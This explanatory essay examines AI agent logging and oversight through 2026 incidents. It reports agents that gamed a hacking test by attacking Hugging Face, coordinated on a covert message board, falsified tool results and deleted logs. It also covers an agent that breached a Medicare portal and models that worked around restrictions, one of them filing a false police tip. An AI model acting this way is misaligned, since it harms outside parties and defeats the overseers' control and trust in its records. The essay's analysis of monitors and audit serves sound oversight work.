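In July, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some found a way to leave each other messages on a shared server. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test was scored. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which does safety research.

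OpenAI held transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, the contents of the message board, and alerts from its security monitoring. Hugging Face held the traces the intruders left on its machines. Neither company could read the other's records.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. The agents got into its production systems on 11 July, and it had cut them off by 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. Neither company yet knew that the agents were OpenAI's. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

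OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began. Its staff were investigating a separate alert when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. A few matching details therefore linked two sets of records that shared no format.

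OpenAI's records had shown signs of trouble much earlier. Its technical report describes an alert on 27 June that led staff to the hacking test and an earlier version of the message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the shared server failed, other staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server, OpenAI reported the software flaw to the product's maker on 6 July, and testing resumed on 7 July. Staff had seen the warning signs but misjudged them, and no format could have prevented that.

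### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited Wijk and colleagues to examine the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at its offices over three visits. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they objected that this set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a broader search for agents that had used the message board and gave them 1,196 more transcripts, some of them duplicates.

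The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available. The investigators devised their own method and checked it against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A shared format could have spared them this work, since Sharif's draft requires a timestamp for each action and an OpenTelemetry span has start and end times.

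Changing the format would not have fixed other weaknesses. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls whose results an agent had falsified. A signature or hash chain would not have exposed these false results. The investigators found small experiments that were easy to spot, but they might have missed more skilful falsification. OpenAI reported that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are compatible if those systems read a different copy, but neither report settles whether they do.

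Where OpenAI kept the logs mattered more. Some agents edited or deleted logs in their own workspaces, but this didn't affect OpenAI's transcripts, which came from elsewhere. Wijk and colleagues found no successful change to the original transcripts up to 13 July. This is good practical evidence for keeping a record where the party it describes can't change it.

After that date the evidence is less secure. Agents had gained control of more of OpenAI's systems by 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy the message board until the next day. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board significantly, but could not rule it out. If OpenAI had regularly sent fingerprints of its transcripts to an outside custodian, investigators could have checked whether the transcripts had been changed later. That would not have protected the board, because nobody had set it up as a log.

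The board did provide a second record to compare with the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Zhao recommends this kind of comparison as a test of completeness, and here it produced a useful estimate even though neither record was complete.

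Reading the material took more work than collecting it. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI, and their AI assistants produced more than 1,000 pages of analysis, with errors that went unnoticed for some time. Most of the assistants ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Standard fields would have helped the investigators sort and count the material, but not understand the agents' reasoning or the private shorthand in their messages.

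OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. It chose the period the investigators examined, and the agreed list of seven questions left out the effectiveness of its safeguards and its response to the incident. It could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. In return, the investigators could state publicly whether OpenAI had removed anything important without saying so, and they reported that it had not.

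One commenter on the forum LessWrong, where a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* was posted, argued that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could edit it and decide whether to invite the group again. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their decisions about wording and redaction. They stand by their findings and are open about the report's gaps. But the next investigation will also depend on a company's goodwill, whatever format the company uses for its logs.

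### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, another OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it retrieved "both public and non-public files".

OpenAI had a record of the run, which Services Australia could not see. OpenAI's security team found the incident in a later review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to show where the time went:

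| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had documented it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 |
| From then until OpenAI told Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
| From then until the prime minister's office knew | 10 September to about 19 September | 9 |

A shared log format would have had little effect on any of these delays. A faster review would have shortened the first, and a legal deadline for reporting would have shortened the second. For example, if OpenAI had been required to notify the agency within three days of documenting the breach, the agency would have known by 15 August.

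The last delay was partly due to how the warning was sent. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" in an email to an address for tips from the public. Staff saw it about 36 hours later and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. Software companies have long had channels for reporting flaws in each other's products, and OpenAI used such a channel within a day of finding the flaw in its shared server. A report that an AI agent has already broken in is more urgent, but this one was sent the same way as a report of an ordinary flaw.

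The case also shows why the affected party needs its own log. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister as saying that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage". OpenAI offered supporting evidence, but the agency could check it independently only against the agent's requests that its own server had recorded.

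### Anthropic's tests and the false police tip

Anthropic first disclosed in late July that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. The company attributed the problem to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet.

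A later search covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The four cases it describes all came from tests that the same partner had built. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anyone comparing those instructions with a log of network traffic would have seen the contradiction as soon as a model reached an outside website. Anthropic notified the affected parties.

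On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covered further actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

In one of the cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had the tip, which had been marked as spam, and Anthropic had a record of the run, but neither could see the other's record. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

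A shared format might have helped most in this case. If the agent had signed its web request under Web Bot Auth, the police could have seen that the tip came from a program at an address belonging to Anthropic and called the company the same day. But the police website would have had to check signatures, and Anthropic would have had to turn on signing for agents in internal tests.

### Four remedies applied to the three cases

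The table gives a rough judgement of what each remedy would have changed:

| Remedy | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common format | Less work for investigators, but probably no earlier warning | Little | Possible same-day identification, if the agent signed its requests |
| Independent custody | A check on later changes to transcripts | Little, since nobody disputed OpenAI's record | Little |
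| Outside access | A wider investigation, and an earlier warning if outsiders had been monitoring continuously | Earlier discovery only with continuous monitoring | Earlier discovery only with continuous monitoring |
| Duty to report | Possibly a warning weeks earlier | A warning at least 26 days earlier, with a three-day limit | A faster warning once Anthropic had found the incident |

The entry on reporting for Hugging Face is based on OpenAI's finding that its agents used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face on 26 May. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. But around the same time, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. If the law had required OpenAI to investigate and report such cases, Hugging Face might have learned more than six weeks before the attack that OpenAI's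 agents were using its customers' credentials.

A reporting duty is weak on its own because a company cannot report an incident it has not found. If the duty starts only when the company becomes aware of an incident, the company could even benefit from not looking. The reporting duty would therefore need to be combined with a duty to review records within a set time, which is easier to enforce if the records show outsiders when they were reviewed.

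Independent custody did not matter much in the Medicare and police cases because both companies found the incidents and chose to disclose them. Such cases are poor evidence of how companies behave when they want to hide something. If a company denied that its agent had done anything, a fingerprint held by someone else would be far more valuable.

### What open formats would add

The first argument for open formats is that investigators could reuse their tools. Wijk and colleagues designed their method to reconstruct times from one company's transcripts. If they investigated Anthropic next, they might have to devise a new one. With a shared format, a university or a consumer group could write a program once and use it on any company's records, much as engineers use one monitoring product for agents from several suppliers.

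A shared format could also make companies' figures comparable. OpenAI reviewed "billions" of runs and Anthropic 481 million transcripts, but these figures can't be used to compare how often their agents misbehave. A run and a transcript may be different units, and each company decided for itself what counted as an incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that AI companies systematically log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones more deeply. The results would be comparable only if companies agreed on what counts as an incident as well as on field names.

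Joining records across firms is harder than supporters sometimes suggest, because shared identifiers work only when the agent's software passes them on. This makes them more useful for investigating mistakes than break-ins. In the flight example by Kühlewind and Birkholz, an agent buys the wrong ticket while trying to do its job, so each company would probably receive the identifier. An agent that is using someone else's credentials to avoid restrictions has no reason to forward one. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to rely on details that the agents left behind.

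Shared formats could plausibly make audits cheaper, but the savings are hard to estimate. Bindschaedler and colleagues found that structured fields made searches for policy checks and delegations far more accurate. But in the Hugging Face case, much of the expense came from using AI to read millions of words of reasoning. A shared format would have reduced the preparation, but most of that reading would still have been necessary. It would probably save more in a routine audit, where the questions are narrower, such as whether each outgoing email had an approval.

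### How a format could weaken oversight

One objection is that the minimum fields become the most that anyone records. OpenTelemetry's conventions partly support this, since they leave an email's recipient out of a trace unless someone turns that field on. But OpenAI kept full transcripts with the agents' reasoning, well beyond what the AI Act or OpenTelemetry requires, because researchers use such transcripts to study and improve models. A manufacturer that buys an office agent has no such use for them and is more likely to accept the defaults. The objection is therefore stronger for companies that use agents than for those that develop the leading models. Standards bodies could partly address this objection by requiring more fields for actions with outside consequences.

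Critics also worry that logging will become a substitute for limits on what agents can do. OpenAI's handling of the June alert supports this concern, since the test continued even though OpenAI had evidence that agents were misusing a server. After the incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic added limits. OpenAI restricted outbound network access for its research systems, and Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes software that detects a model's attempt to escape a test and blocks the action before it runs.

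These changes also rely on records. OpenAI now uses AI monitors to read agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds something worrying. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI claims that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but the company is judging its own system with hindsight. The June alert also reached staff, and the test continued anyway. The rule about pausing may matter more than the monitor, because it changes what happens when people are unsure.

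Another concern is that companies will certify themselves. Wijk and colleagues had to take OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing critical to the incident had happened between 26 June and 6 July. Numbered records held by an outside custodian, as in Emirdag's draft, could have let them check some of this, but not actions that OpenAI's software had never recorded. A badge stating that a company's logs follow a standard would provide even less assurance, particularly if the companies with the most influence over the standard also decided who could use the badge.

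The objection about access is the hardest to answer. A company can follow an open format perfectly and show its logs to nobody. In all three cases the AI company decided what outsiders learned, and when. A published format lets a regulator or court ask for specific records, such as those of every outgoing web request between two dates, but only if it already has the right to ask for them.

### What the AI Agent Index found

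The *2025 AI Agent Index*, compiled by Staufer and colleagues, tests what a common form can achieve. The researchers filled in the same 45 fields for each of 30 prominent agents, using information available by the end of 2025. They found no public information for 198 of the 1,350 entries, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

The gaps were concentrated in the safety entries, which matter most for oversight. Of the 240 safety entries, 135 (56%) had no public information, compared with 63 (about 6%) of the other 1,110. Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026) reports that 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results and 23 had no information about third-party testing.

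Agents with more autonomy were not much better documented. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* identifies 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. Only four had any disclosed safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers often publish evaluations of the underlying model, but these may not cover what happens once the model has tools and permissions. Staufer called the contrast between what developers publish about capabilities and about safety "a weaker form of safety washing".

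The Index supports both sides of the argument about formats. Because the researchers asked the same questions about every agent, readers can see which answers each developer left out. Without a common form, an agent with no published safety results might have gone unnoticed. But the form did not make anyone supply the missing information.

The Index covers only public documents, so it does not show whether a developer keeps good logs in private, and some developers may have published more during 2026. The record of the year's incidents may also be biased. In the Index, three of the four agents with disclosed safety evaluations come from OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies whose incidents are best documented. Other developers' agents may have behaved better, or those developers may have looked less carefully or disclosed less.

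Most of the agents also did not tell other parties by default that they were AI. A website's log may therefore not indicate that an agent made a request, which makes the log less useful to an auditor who wants to compare it with the developer's record.

### The privacy of people who use agents

The investigations of 2026 mostly avoided the privacy problems that would arise with ordinary users. The runs in the Hugging Face case were tests and contained no customer data, so OpenAI could give outsiders more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts. It removed material from the published report mainly to protect trade secrets. If the agents had been working for customers, the transcripts might have included those customers' health information, finances and private messages.

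Flanagan argued in December that people should first ask why they want to identify an agent. If the purpose is to establish liability, an investigator may need to know who was involved and what authority they gave. A website that wants to offer agents a simpler way to shop needs much less. One that wants to block malicious requests may need something different. A single identifier that served all these purposes would give most recipients more information than they needed.

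The harm could be worse than with ordinary web tracking, because a browsing history shows only which pages a person visited, while an agent's instructions may state why, along with the person's budget, limits and fallback plans. Flanagan mentions people who use agents because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, and people looking for affordable housing or planning for retirement.

Flanagan does not conclude that agents should be anonymous. A service can check that an agent has authority to act without learning who gave it. In the contract example, the lawyer's mail server could accept a signed statement that an authorised employee had approved the message. Only the manufacturer's permission server would hold the employee's name, and an investigator could ask for it after a dispute began. Keeping the name off the mail server would also limit the damage if someone stole its logs.

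Under this arrangement, the company that holds the name must keep the link for as long as a dispute might arise and be willing or obliged to reveal it. If the manufacturer deleted the link after a month, whoever made the mistake would stay anonymous along with everyone else.

Longer retention and wider access make records more useful for oversight and more dangerous for users. A format can reduce this conflict by separating message content from the facts of an action and by giving each service a different identifier. Someone must still decide how long to keep the content and who may read it. The monitoring that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted after the incidents makes this decision more urgent, because similar monitoring of customers' agents would mean reading far more than one disputed email.

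### The White House Accord

In September 2026, six companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with the US government, known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The original commitments had no dates. In early December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

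| Date | What each company should have by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | An auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal rules for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | A compliance review by independent board members (a goal only) |

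None of these items names a record format, and it is unconfirmed whether the Accord's full text does. The list also does not specify which logs the auditors may see, whether they may publish their findings, or when they must finish. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the Accord as "nonbinding", so a company that missed a deadline would face embarrassment but no penalty under the Accord.

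The deadlines could still improve on what happened in the summer, when OpenAI brought in Wijk and colleagues after an attack. An auditor hired by 31 December could examine a company's records before the next attack. But if each of the six companies hired a different auditor and kept its own format, the government would receive six reports that it could not easily compare.

Another difficulty is that the companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for their controls, and Zhao's conditions for an auditable claim include a stated policy to test it against. Suppose a company then promises in its standards that staff will pause a test if they cannot explain a serious alert within 30 minutes. To check this, the auditor would need a timestamped list of alerts and pauses from a system that the research team cannot edit. The published commitments do not require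 the company to keep such a list or hand it over.
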